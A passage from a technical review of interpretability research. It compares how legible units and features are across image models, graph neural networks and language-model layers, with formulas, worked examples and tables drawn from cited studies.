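Accuracy dropped sharply at the first step, to query images at the 99th percentile, even though these still activate the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of ImageNet images do. It kept falling as the queries became less extreme, and with synthetic references it came close to chance. The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

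This would be an unfair test if a unit responded very strongly to one thing, such as zebras, and moderately to another, such as fences, because references full of zebras would not help anyone recognise a fence. The researchers looked for separate humps in the distribution of activations and found a single one that tapered off smoothly. That makes two distinct behaviours less likely, although a polysemantic unit could also produce a smooth distribution. A simpler explanation is that people learn what activates a unit most strongly but not much about the rest of its range. The low correlations that Oikarinen and colleagues later found between short descriptions and units' activations also suggest this.

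### Replacing the observers with a formula

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) estimated that testing every unit of GoogLeNet on people would cost about $25,000, so they automated the task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Their Machine Interpretability Score uses DreamSim, a model that its developers tuned on human judgements to rate how similar two images look.

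Call the strongly activating references E⁺, the weakly activating ones E⁻, the strong query q⁺ and the weak query q⁻. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query and a set of references. The first step is to calculate how much more each query resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

The estimated probability of a correct choice is then

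p = σ(α · (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α controls how confident the choices are. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials with different images.

In an example with invented numbers, the strong query has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, so Δ⁺ is 0.30. For the weak query, these averages are 0.35 and 0.45, so Δ⁻ is −0.10. The difference between Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ is 0.40, so with α = 5, p is σ(2), or about 0.88. If both queries resembled the references equally, p would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

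The formula has one adjustable number, α, which the researchers fitted on 5 per cent of the units from the 2023 study. Across all the units in that study, the automated score had a correlation of 0.80 with the human score. Even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82, because each human score is a noisy average of only about 30 answers. For whole-model averages, the correlation was 0.98. With two older similarity measures in place of DreamSim, the correlations for single units were only about 0.5 and 0.7.

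Predicting new results is harder than matching old data, so the researchers also ran a new experiment. They chose untested units from GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, taking the 42 with the highest automated scores and the 42 with the lowest in each network. The high groups averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low groups averaged 0.63 and 0.59. The 236 people who did the task found the high-scoring units easier than random ones and the low-scoring units harder. The correlation on these new units was 0.85.

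### 835 models and 70 million units

An automated score let Zimmermann and colleagues test nearly every layer of 835 image models, more than 70 million units. Doing this with people would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units scored around 0.95 in almost every model. Models differed mainly in their worst units, and those with the widest spread had a separate cluster of units scoring barely above 0.5.

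The larger sample did show an effect of layer position. On average, scores start high, fall over the first fifth of the network, then rise steadily until the last tenth, where they drop again. Oikarinen and Weng's ratings for ResNet-50 followed a similar pattern, though their low point came further into the network.

For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between position and score was 0.85. The researchers calculated it after sorting the layers into 30 groups by position and averaging the scores in each group. Averaging removes most of the variation between layers, so the figure overstates how well position predicts any particular layer's score. The effect is also small, with all the group averages roughly between 0.78 and 0.90. Group normalisation layers, a common type, showed no overall trend. The near-zero correlations in most of the nine models from 2023 are compatible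 with the new curve, because a slight rise that bends down at both ends is hard to detect in a few dozen units.

Wider layers scored higher too. Among convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between relative width and score was 0.94, though across only five group averages. For batch normalisation layers, it was 0.41. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a hint that designers who want legible units should widen layers instead of adding more of them. Superposition may explain the pattern, since fewer features have to share units in a wider layer. But the width figures compare layers within the same network, and the researchers acknowledge that they may partly reflect position, because convolutional networks usually get wider towards the output. The comparison between ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 avoids this problem, and it found no gain from the extra width.

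More accurate models tended to be less legible, with a correlation of −0.54 between ImageNet accuracy and average score. Models that differ in accuracy also differ in age, size and design, so the correlation alone is weak evidence about the cause. The researchers got stronger evidence by training a single ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet and computing the score after each one. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, mostly because of the later layers, then declined while accuracy kept rising.

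They suggest that the network begins with simple detectors for colours and shapes, which help a little with many classes. Blue, for instance, makes a fish more likely. Training then replaces these with more complex detectors that are harder to recognise. If so, the score partly measures how simple a unit's pattern looks. Even the untrained network scored above chance, apparently because its random units responded to colour.

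### Better models with clearer units

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite relationship in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. Their method, SemanticLens, collects the images that most activate a unit, crops them to the relevant part and uses a model such as CLIP to turn each crop into a vector that reflects its meaning. A unit's clarity is the average cosine similarity across all pairs of these vectors. It is high when the images have an obvious common theme.

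A second measure, for polysemanticity, uses an algorithm to sort the vectors into two groups, adds up each group, and subtracts the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. For a unit that responds to dogs and cars, one group would hold the dogs and the other the cars, so the sums would differ and the measure would be high. In user studies with more than 218 crowdworkers, the measures correlated with human judgements at above 0.74.

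Dreyer and colleagues applied these measures to the units just before the output of popular ImageNet models. Vision transformers and smaller, less accurate convolutional networks usually scored as less interpretable. ResNet50v2 had clearer units than ResNet-50, which has the same architecture but was trained for less time and is less accurate.

The choice of layers may account for much of the conflict. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over almost the whole network, whereas Dreyer and colleagues looked only near its end, where longer training makes units more specific to single classes. For example, ResNet-50 used one unit for the mop-like textures of both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, while ResNet50v2 had a unit just for the Komondor. The images that most activate such a specific unit will have a clear common theme. Both results could be correct if earlier layers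 lose their simple colour and shape detectors during the same training. Nobody has yet confirmed this by computing both measures on the same layers.

SemanticLens provides no better evidence about the effect of total depth, because ResNet-18 is both shallower and much narrower than ResNet-101, with 512 units before the output instead of 2,048. Dreyer and colleagues think ResNet-18's higher polysemanticity comes from being narrower. They attribute the low scores of vision transformers partly to the absence of ReLU, since a network without it can more easily represent several concepts in one unit. They also made units clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant by penalizing activations during training, without changing the architecture.

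### Right answers by elimination

All the forced-choice results rest on the assumption that someone who picks the right query has understood the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They noticed that the weakly activating references can reveal the answer. If all of those references show corn and one of the queries does too, a participant can infer that the other query is correct without knowing what the unit responds to.

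In a control experiment, participants saw images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, in place of the strongly activating references. Such images reveal almost nothing about the unit, so participants should have scored 50 per cent. They scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6 per cent on the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials), both significantly above chance.

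The shortcut therefore helps more with ResNet-50 than with the vision transformer, which makes raw scores hard to compare. In the 2023 study, people scored 83 per cent on ResNet-50 and 80 per cent on the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 or 27 for the transformer, which reverses their order. This correction is crude, because someone who recognises the pattern doesn't need elimination. The original three-point gap was also well below the ten points that Zimmermann and colleagues considered practically relevant. Still, a bias of several points that varies between models could easily create or hide differences of the size these studies report.

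The Machine Interpretability Score probably has the same flaw. Rearranging its formula gives

Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

The second bracket depends only on the weakly activating references, so it can be large even when the strongly activating references carry no information and the first bracket is zero. Close agreement with human scores does not rule this out, because the people who produced those scores could use the same shortcut. Some of the differences among the 835 models, and some of the variation with layer position, may therefore reflect how easy it is to recognise images that activate a unit only weakly. Colin and colleagues ran the control on only two models and did not compare layers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

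### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants cannot solve by elimination. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and tested the autoencoder's features instead of single units. In an earlier paper, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), the same group had found that tests of single units can hide differences between models, because superposition affects some models more than others.

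To compare similar features across models, the researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories. For each photograph, they selected the three features that contributed most to each model's prediction, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. For every feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing where it was active in those photographs.

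In the "where" task, people clicked on the spot in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Let p be the share of the photograph's pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and p_μ the share with a value below the average. The score is

0.5 · p / p_μ if p is below p_μ

0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ) otherwise

A click on a place with exactly average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the peak scores 1. If a feature is active in one small spot, so that 80 per cent of pixels are below average, a click on a pixel more active than 90 per cent of the image scores 0.75. For a diffuse feature with half its pixels below average, a click at the same percentile scores 0.9. Random clicks would average 0.35 on the first feature and 0.5 on the second, so the scale gives no advantage to features with small areas of activation.

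In the "what" task, people wrote a short description. Colin and colleagues scored its plausibility by using CLIP to measure its similarity to crops of the nine photographs. Mismatched descriptions score about 0.19. They also used a language model to measure agreement, meaning how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

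Two of the six models, ViT-S and the wider ViT-B, are vision transformers trained with class labels. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. The "where" scores below are out of 100, and people rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

| Model | Where | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
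|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (class labels) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (class labels) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The study compared six models trained in different ways. Because all six have twelve layers and the study examined only the last representation of each, it can't show how total depth or layer position affects legibility. Every foundation model scored below ViT-B, which is the same size, on all three measures of legibility. People's confidence was a poor indicator of legibility, as they felt most confident about DINOv2, which came last for both pointing and agreement.

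ViT-B kept its lead in several checks. It still ranked first when the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, although the smaller ViT-S then fell behind DINOv3 and CLIP. Sparse autoencoder features can change between training runs, and only about half of those for CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match in a second run. Keeping only the matched features changed no model's "where" score by more than 3.3 points. The design may still favour models trained on class labels, because the researchers selected features by their contribution to ImageNet classification and illustrated them with ImageNet photographs.

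Accuracy was not a statistically significant predictor of legibility, and Colin and colleagues conclude that the two are largely independent. But with six models, only a very strong relationship could have reached significance. ImageNet accuracy correlated negatively with all three measures, from −0.48 to −0.60, close to the −0.54 that Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 models, so a moderate trade-off remains possible.

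The best predictor was locality, or how far a feature's activation concentrates in a small part of the image. For a heatmap x with n pixels, the researchers measured it as

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 when the activation is the same everywhere and 1 when it falls on a single pixel. With four pixels, two of them equally active and two inactive, it is 0.59. Across the six models, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the "where" score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. A feature that is active only on a turtle's shell gives people something definite to point at and name, while one that covers half the scene leaves them guessing which part matters.

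Models also scored higher when their representations matched people's judgments of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. Matching people on finer distinctions, such as between butterfly species, made no detectable difference. Models with more local features may also tend to have more human-like categories, and six models are too few to separate the two explanations.

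The 2023 study looked for a similar link in single units and found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people predicted it. Superposition could explain the difference, since a polysemantic unit may be active in one small spot of each image and still respond to a different thing every time. DINOv3 offers some further support for locality. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and its "where" score was 8.6 points higher than DINOv2's, although the two models differ in other ways too.

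## Graph neural networks with three layers and with ten

Research on graph neural networks offers a more direct comparison of depths than the image studies, whose networks also differed in design, width or training. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds, and a graph neural network predicts something about single nodes or the whole graph. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) trained networks with three layers and with ten on the same two datasets and scored their units by the same method. The ten-layer networks were generally harder to interpret, but they were also less accurate, and the scoring method uses a vocabulary of concepts that suits early layers.

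### Message passing

Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes it, for example its type of atom. Every layer then updates each node's list by mixing it with the lists of the node's neighbours, a step known as message passing. In a simple version, the new numbers for node i are

h_i(ℓ+1) = ReLU(W · average of h_j(ℓ) over node i and its neighbours)

where ℓ is the layer and W is a set of learned weights that all nodes share. A unit therefore has one activation for each node, much as a channel in an image network has one for each place in the picture.

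After one layer, a node's numbers depend on its direct neighbours. After two layers they also depend on the neighbours' neighbours, and after k layers on everything up to k steps away. In a three-layer network, a node's numbers cannot depend on anything four steps away. Adding layers to a graph network therefore adds stages of processing and also lets each node draw on a larger part of the graph.

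### Matching units to logical rules

Xuanyuan and colleagues adapted Network Dissection to graphs. They replaced its labelled images with a short list of simple node properties for each dataset. The list for MUTAG, a set of molecules that do or do not cause mutations, includes "is a carbon atom", "is next to a nitrogen atom", "has exactly three neighbours" and "has a neighbour with exactly two neighbours". A computer can check these properties on any molecule, so nobody has to label examples by hand.

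Single properties are too crude to describe most units, so the method combines them into rules with AND, OR and NOT. Because testing every possible rule would take too long, a beam search scores all the single properties, keeps the ten best, extends each with every other property or its negation, and again keeps the ten best. The score is the overlap measure from Network Dissection multiplied by the share of the unit's total activation that falls on nodes the rule covers.

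An invented molecule has three oxygen atoms, two of them in a nitro group (NO₂). A unit has an activation of 1 on each nitro oxygen and activations totalling 0.5 on the other atoms, each below the threshold. The rule "is oxygen" covers three atoms, two of which are in the unit's mask, so the overlap is 2/3. The share of activation is 2/2.5 = 0.8, and the score is 0.53. The rule "is oxygen AND is next to nitrogen" covers only the two nitro oxygens, which raises the score to 0.8.

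In a three-layer network trained on MUTAG, Xuanyuan and colleagues found one unit that detected carbon rings and another that detected NO₂ groups, both of which chemists associate with mutations. A third unit responded to whatever belonged to neither structure. At least three units detected NO₂ in slightly different ways, so removing any one of them would reveal little about whether the network needs the concept.

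Another network sorted Reddit threads into discussions and question-and-answer sessions. One of its units detected a few users replying to many others, as experts do when they answer questions. In a network that predicted film genres from graphs of actors, many units reached a perfect score of 1 with rules that used only the number of neighbours.

The researchers found these concepts more interpretable than those reported for image and language models, and they attribute this to the small number of layers. Another possible explanation is that the units are easier to describe because the data are simpler. In the film graphs, a unit can respond to little except the pattern of connections, and MUTAG has only seven types of atom.

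On MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, the units that most influenced the choice between classes had middling scores of around 0.5, so a high score also does not identify the units that matter most.

### Ten layers instead of three

To test depth, Xuanyuan and colleagues trained ten-layer networks on MUTAG and Reddit-Binary and scored the units after every layer. They repeated this three times for each dataset, with different splits into training and test data. The average score fell from the early layers to the late ones, and the last layer was typically less legible than the last layer of a shallow network. These effects of layer position and, more tentatively, of total depth are the opposite of those Bau and colleagues inferred for image classifiers.

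The list of properties may explain part of the decline. Each property for these two datasets depends only on what lies within two steps of the node, and joining properties with AND or OR does not extend that range. A unit in layer 8 can respond to a structure eight steps across, but no rule in the search can describe one. Even the carbon-ring detector is an approximation, because opposite atoms in a six-atom ring are three steps apart and no rule can test whether the ring closes. The list therefore favours early layers, unlike Broden's vocabulary, which favoured late ones. Repeating the experiment with properties that reach further would show how much of the decline remains.

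Xuanyuan and colleagues also trained networks for between 1 and 400 passes through the data and scored the last layer of each. Longer training generally lowered the scores, sometimes without improving accuracy. On MUTAG, networks trained for 100 and for 400 passes were equally accurate on test data but differed greatly in legibility. On Reddit-Binary, accuracy improved over the first 50 passes with little loss of legibility. After that, legibility dropped sharply while accuracy barely rose. Zimmermann and colleagues later saw a similar decline in a ResNet-50, so the effect is not limited to graph networks. Because training time affects legibility, a fair comparison of depths has to control for it.

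### Over-smoothing

Xuanyuan and colleagues suspect that the low accuracy of the ten-layer networks comes from over-smoothing, in which repeated message passing makes the nodes' activations more and more alike. They suggest that over-smoothing may also be linked to the loss of legibility, but they did not test this link.

Three nodes in a row are enough to show the effect. Give them the values 1, 0 and 0, and let each layer replace a node's value with the average of its own value and its neighbours' values:

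| Layers | Left | Middle | Right | Gap between the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.347 | 0.287 | 0.222 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 0.2862 | 0.2857 | 0.2852 | 1/1024 |

The gap halves each time because both end nodes average with the same middle node. If the ends hold a and c and the middle holds b, the new gap is (a + b)/2 − (b + c)/2, which equals (a − c)/2.

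This smoothing would directly lower the legibility score. Suppose the concept is "left node". At the start, all the activation is on that node, so the score is 1. After ten layers, a well-chosen threshold can still separate the left node from the others, but only a third of the total activation is on it, so the score is about 0.33.

This example has no learned weights and no nonlinearity, and either could change the outcome. A layer that subtracted 2/7 from each value, applied a ReLU and multiplied by 2,048 would turn the last row back into almost exactly 1, 0 and 0. *Backward Oversmoothing* (2025) argues that ordinary training generally fails to find weights that counteract the smoothing, even though such weights would improve the network's predictions.

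Xuanyuan and colleagues used a weighted form of averaging to combine neighbours for Reddit-Binary, but their standard networks for MUTAG add the neighbours' numbers instead. With plain addition, the three nodes hold 1,682, 2,378 and 1,681 after ten layers. The two end nodes still differ by 1, but that gap is now tiny relative to their values, and the number of neighbours is the main difference between the nodes. *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) counts both outcomes as over-smoothing, since activations can either become nearly constant or depend only on a node's number of neighbours.

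Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. In *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?*, Zhang, Higham and colleagues (2025) report that typical graph networks lose accuracy with as few as ten layers, but that the usual measures, which compare neighbouring nodes, detect the problem only in much deeper networks. They propose measuring how many independent directions the activations occupy. If every node's activations are a multiple of the same list of numbers, they can differ in size but still occupy only one direction, which leaves little room for separate concepts.

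*The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (2025) instead attributes the problem to vanishing gradients, an old problem in which the training signal shrinks as it passes back through the layers, so the early ones barely learn. It cites experiments in which repeated averaging without the learned weights did no significant damage. If this is right, the ten-layer networks may have been hard to read because they trained badly. That seems to conflict with the finding that briefly trained networks are easier to read, although a network stopped early may differ from one that cannot train properly.

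*Position* (2026), a paper that questions the harm from over-smoothing on real data, points out that a network can pass messages only a few times and still process each node's numbers through any number of layers. This design is one remedy for over-smoothing, and comparing it with ordinary deep networks would show whether legibility falls because of the extra mixing between nodes or the extra processing. The ten-layer networks of Xuanyuan and colleagues had more of both, so their results don't separate the two causes.

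### Clusters of nodes: GCExplainer

Matching single units to rules misses any concept that a layer spreads over several units. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) had already avoided this by using all of a layer's units together. It adapts ACE, the image method that clusters activations, to the last message-passing layer of a trained network. The k-means algorithm sorts the nodes into k clusters, placing each node in the cluster whose average activations are closest to its own. Each cluster is a candidate concept. To interpret it, a person looks at the five nodes nearest its centre, each drawn with all the nodes up to n steps away. The person chooses both k and n.

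Two measures help with the choice. Purity compares the drawings within a cluster by graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes, such as adding or deleting a node or an edge, that turns one graph into another. A distance of 0 means the drawings are identical, so lower is better. Completeness is the accuracy of a decision tree that predicts each node's class from its cluster alone. Unlike the ratio Yeh and colleagues set out, it does not correct for chance.

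BA-Shapes is an artificial graph of 700 nodes for which the correct answer is known. Its makers attached 80 "houses" of five nodes each to a random network of 300 nodes and added some random edges. The task is to tell whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house or outside the houses. Always answering "outside" would be right about 43 per cent of the time.

| Clusters (k) | Completeness | Edit distance, n = 1 | Edit distance, n = 2 | Edit distance, n = 3 |
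|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.810 | 8.375 | 1.000 | 6.000 |
| 10 | 0.964 | 3.500 | 3.375 | 5.500 |
| 15 | 0.956 | 3.455 | 2.417 | 0.000 |

Completeness does not depend on n, which affects only how far the drawings extend. With five clusters, different kinds of node are grouped together and the tree makes more mistakes. Ten clusters are enough for the tree to match the network's accuracy of 95.6 per cent. Drawings that extend two steps show a whole house, whereas three steps bring in irrelevant parts of the random graph. Magister and colleagues therefore prefer ten clusters (k = 10) and two steps (n = 2), although five clusters gave a lower edit distance at the same n.

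The perfect purity for k = 15 and n = 3 is somewhat suspect. Edit distance is slow to compute, so the researchers compared only the three drawings nearest each cluster's centre and left out those with more than 15 nodes. Drawings that extend three steps often have many nodes, so the average may come from very few clusters.

Magister and colleagues recommend the last message-passing layer because they expect later layers to separate concepts better. They test this in an appendix by clustering every layer. The table gives the results for k-means on unaltered activations, with the message-passing layers in order. Tree-Cycles is another artificial graph, a tree with rings of six nodes attached.

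| Dataset and measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes, completeness | 0.612 | 0.752 | 0.964 | none |
| Tree-Cycles, completeness | 0.841 | 0.807 | 0.949 | none |
| Tree-Cycles, edit distance | 1.200 | 0.286 | 1.167 | none |
| Reddit-Binary, completeness | 0.924 | 0.969 | 0.949 | 0.952 |
| Reddit-Binary, edit distance | 0.923 | 2.033 | 2.825 | 2.731 |

On the artificial graphs, the last layer has the most complete concepts. Like the rise in probe accuracy that Alain and Bengio found in ResNet-50, this is expected, because completeness measures how well the clusters separate the classes that the network learned to predict. Purity, which is closer to what a person sees, does not improve in the same way. The purest clusters are in the first layer on Reddit-Binary and in the second layer on Tree-Cycles. On BA-Shapes, purity was also best in early layers.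 Later layers can therefore be more useful for predicting the class even though their clusters are harder to recognise.

The networks for different datasets had between three and seven message-passing layers, but comparing them doesn't show the effect of total depth, because the tasks differed as well. The seven-layer network for trees with grids attached reached a completeness of 0.965. A six-layer network reached only 0.678 on a harder task, telling apart eight classes in two joined copies of a graph like BA-Shapes.

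### From drawings to tests, and from explanations to layers

GCExplainer relies on a person to decide what a set of drawings has in common. *GCI* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2023) makes this step testable by having the person write the interpretation as a small program that checks whether a graph has some property, such as containing a square. The interpretation's score is the share of graphs in the cluster that have the property. A vague interpretation can score highly, since "contains at least one node" would always score 100%, so *GCI* also measures how well a set of interpretations predicts the final label. On a task about which molecules can pass from the blood into the brain, interpretations based on standard chemical groups scored 0.76, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

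Other work builds the clusters into the network. In *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (Magister, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022), a late layer turns each node's activations into a code of zeros and ones. Nodes with the same code share a concept, and the final prediction depends only on these concepts. These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and on some datasets their completeness exceeded GCExplainer's by up to about 12 per cent. If the network has coded a node in a ring as part of a grid, a person can change the code, which may correct the prediction.

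Predicting a label for a whole graph also requires pooling, which combines the activations of all its nodes. Averaging them can obscure a small but decisive structure, such as one NO₂ group in a large molecule. *Subgraph Concept Networks* (Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the graph into overlapping parts, extracts a concept from each, and builds the concept for the whole graph from scores of each part's importance.

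In *Concept Graph Convolutions*, Magister and Liò (2026) go further and extract concepts at every layer. Each node carries both ordinary activations and a list of concept strengths, and its message to its neighbours mixes the two in learned proportions. Another learned number sets how much a neighbour's influence depends on its concepts rather than on the connections alone. A stricter version passes on only the concepts. Accuracy was competitive with that of standard graph networks. Extracting concepts at every layer lets researchers follow how a node's concept changes, instead of clustering each layer separately and guessing which clusters correspond.

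### Superposition in shallow and deep graph networks

A layer can have clear concepts even if its single units score low, because superposition can hide them. In *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) looked for superposition in three-layer networks with 16 units per layer. The networks had to detect two combinations of rings, a triangle with a hexagon and a square with a pentagon. Sixteen dimensions are more than enough to give each of the four kinds of ring a direction at right angles to the others. The researchers trained 250 networks of each type and used linear probes to find the direction that represented a node's being in each kind of ring.

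The directions for different rings often nearly coincided. In networks that average over neighbours, 87.8 per cent of runs had at least one pair of rings, usually of similar size, whose directions had a cosine above 0.9 in absolute value. In networks that add neighbours' numbers and process the sum further, 44.4 per cent of runs did. Lack of room cannot explain this. Pertl and colleagues note that a message-passing network has to detect triangles and squares from many of the same short paths, so their directions overlap from the start. They also describe averaging as a smoothing operation that pushes different structures into shared directions. This is the closest evidence so far for a link between smoothing and legibility, but the two types of network differ in other ways, and the study did not vary the number of layers.

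The pooling method also mattered. Taking each unit's maximum over all nodes instead of the average lowered the 87.8 per cent to 78.8. If one unit responds to two structures, its maximum cannot show that both are present, because only the larger activation is kept, so training favours putting them in separate units.

A much deeper graph network, such as Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast, can contain concepts that people recognise. GraphCast passes messages through 16 layers on a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe, with 512 numbers at each point. Each layer adds its result to the existing numbers instead of replacing them, and some edges span long distances, so GraphCast differs from the plain ten-layer networks in more than depth. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on layer 8 and tested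 how well each feature alone could identify tropical cyclones on maps that people had labelled.

They measured this with the F1 score, which is 1 only if a detector finds every case and raises no false alarms. The best feature scored 0.48, and the best single unit scored 0.01. Someone studying only single units would have concluded that layer 8 has no concept of a cyclone. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, the best unit scored 0.30, higher than one of the autoencoders, perhaps because the rivers closely follow the amount of water vapour. No feature matched blocking, a weather pattern in which high pressure stays in place for days. Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although sea ice is not among the model's inputs or outputs.

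Some features were active at particular points of the mesh and reflected the model's construction rather than the weather. As a control, MacMillan and Ouellette trained another autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. This autoencoder's features also followed daily and seasonal cycles, because the input data do, but they mostly marked regions of the globe and looked much less like weather.

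The researchers also changed the cyclone feature while the model was forecasting Hurricane Ida. The storm became stronger or weaker as they strengthened or weakened the feature, but its path stayed roughly the same. Moderate changes kept wind and pressure in physical balance, but a 50 per cent increase made the storm grow without limit. The cyclone feature therefore meets both of Freiesleben's conditions, at least approximately, because it is active when a cyclone is present and changing it changes the forecast.

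## Language models read layer by layer

Language models commonly have dozens of layers, several times as many as the deepest graph networks Xuanyuan and colleagues tested. Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, a running total, so the activations have the same number of coordinates at every layer. Researchers can therefore apply the same tool to every layer and compare the results. No single layer has proved the most legible. Simple facts become readable in early layers, while the answers to some harder questions become readable only in the middle layers. Which layer's features are easiest to describe depends on whether the description covers what activates a feature or how the feature affects the output. There is much less evidence about total depth, and it gives little reason to think extra layers make concepts clearer.

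### Reading a prediction at every layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Write h_ℓ for the residual stream as it enters layer ℓ, and F_ℓ(h_ℓ) for what that layer adds. In a model whose last layer is L, the final total is

h_final = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ) + F_ℓ₊₁(h_ℓ₊₁) + … + F_L(h_L)

The model normalises this total and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

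In 2020 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist proposed reading out a prediction early by leaving out everything the remaining layers would add:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = Norm(h_ℓ) · W_U

The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2, where the predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found it unreliable on several other models. On a sample text, it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read.

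A made-up example shows one reason for such failures. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, the first giving the logit for "Paris" and the second the logit for "Rome". After a middle layer the stream is (1, 2), and the remaining layers add about (3, 0) whatever the input. The final value is about (4, 2), so the model predicts "Paris", but the logit lens applied at the middle layer gives "Rome". Adding the constant (3, 0) before applying the lens would correct this. If the middle layer stored the two logits in the opposite order, the lens would also need a matrix that swaps the coordinates.

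The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues makes both corrections, with a matrix A_ℓ and a constant b_ℓ that it learns separately for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ until the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Because the target is the model's output and not the correct next token, training does not reward the lens for learning things that the model has not learned.

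The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth, and it was less biased. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average probabilities that the logit lens gave to tokens differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits on a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues also tested directions in the model's activations that the tuned lens relied on. Removing them tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output.

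An early layer can therefore look illegible through one lens but readable through another. Both lenses also show only a prediction of the next token, so they can miss a concept that the model will use several words later.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced a newer tool, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens uses a linear map based on how small changes in the activations change the output, averaged over many inputs. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the lens revealed that a standard transformer has a band of middle layers whose contents the model can put into words. These contents were necessary for the model's behaviour and mattered more for flexible tasks than for automatic ones.

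### Concept depth

Researchers can also test each layer for a concept they choose, and there is some reason to expect different concepts to appear at different depths. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) summarises earlier work that divides a language model's processing into four phases. The first layers combine tokens into larger units, the next build features, later ones gather these into candidate predictions, and the last suppress irrelevant features.

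In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on every layer of nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, with 18 to 40 layers each. The probes had to answer yes-or-no questions from nine datasets. These included whether a statement such as "The city of Lodz is in the Dominican Republic" is true, whether a film review is positive, and whether a headline is sarcastic. The Coinflip questions were about whether a coin still shows heads after several people each turn it over or leave it as it is.

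The table gives the accuracy of the probes on Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers.

| Task | First layer | 25% depth | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 0.590 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.950 |
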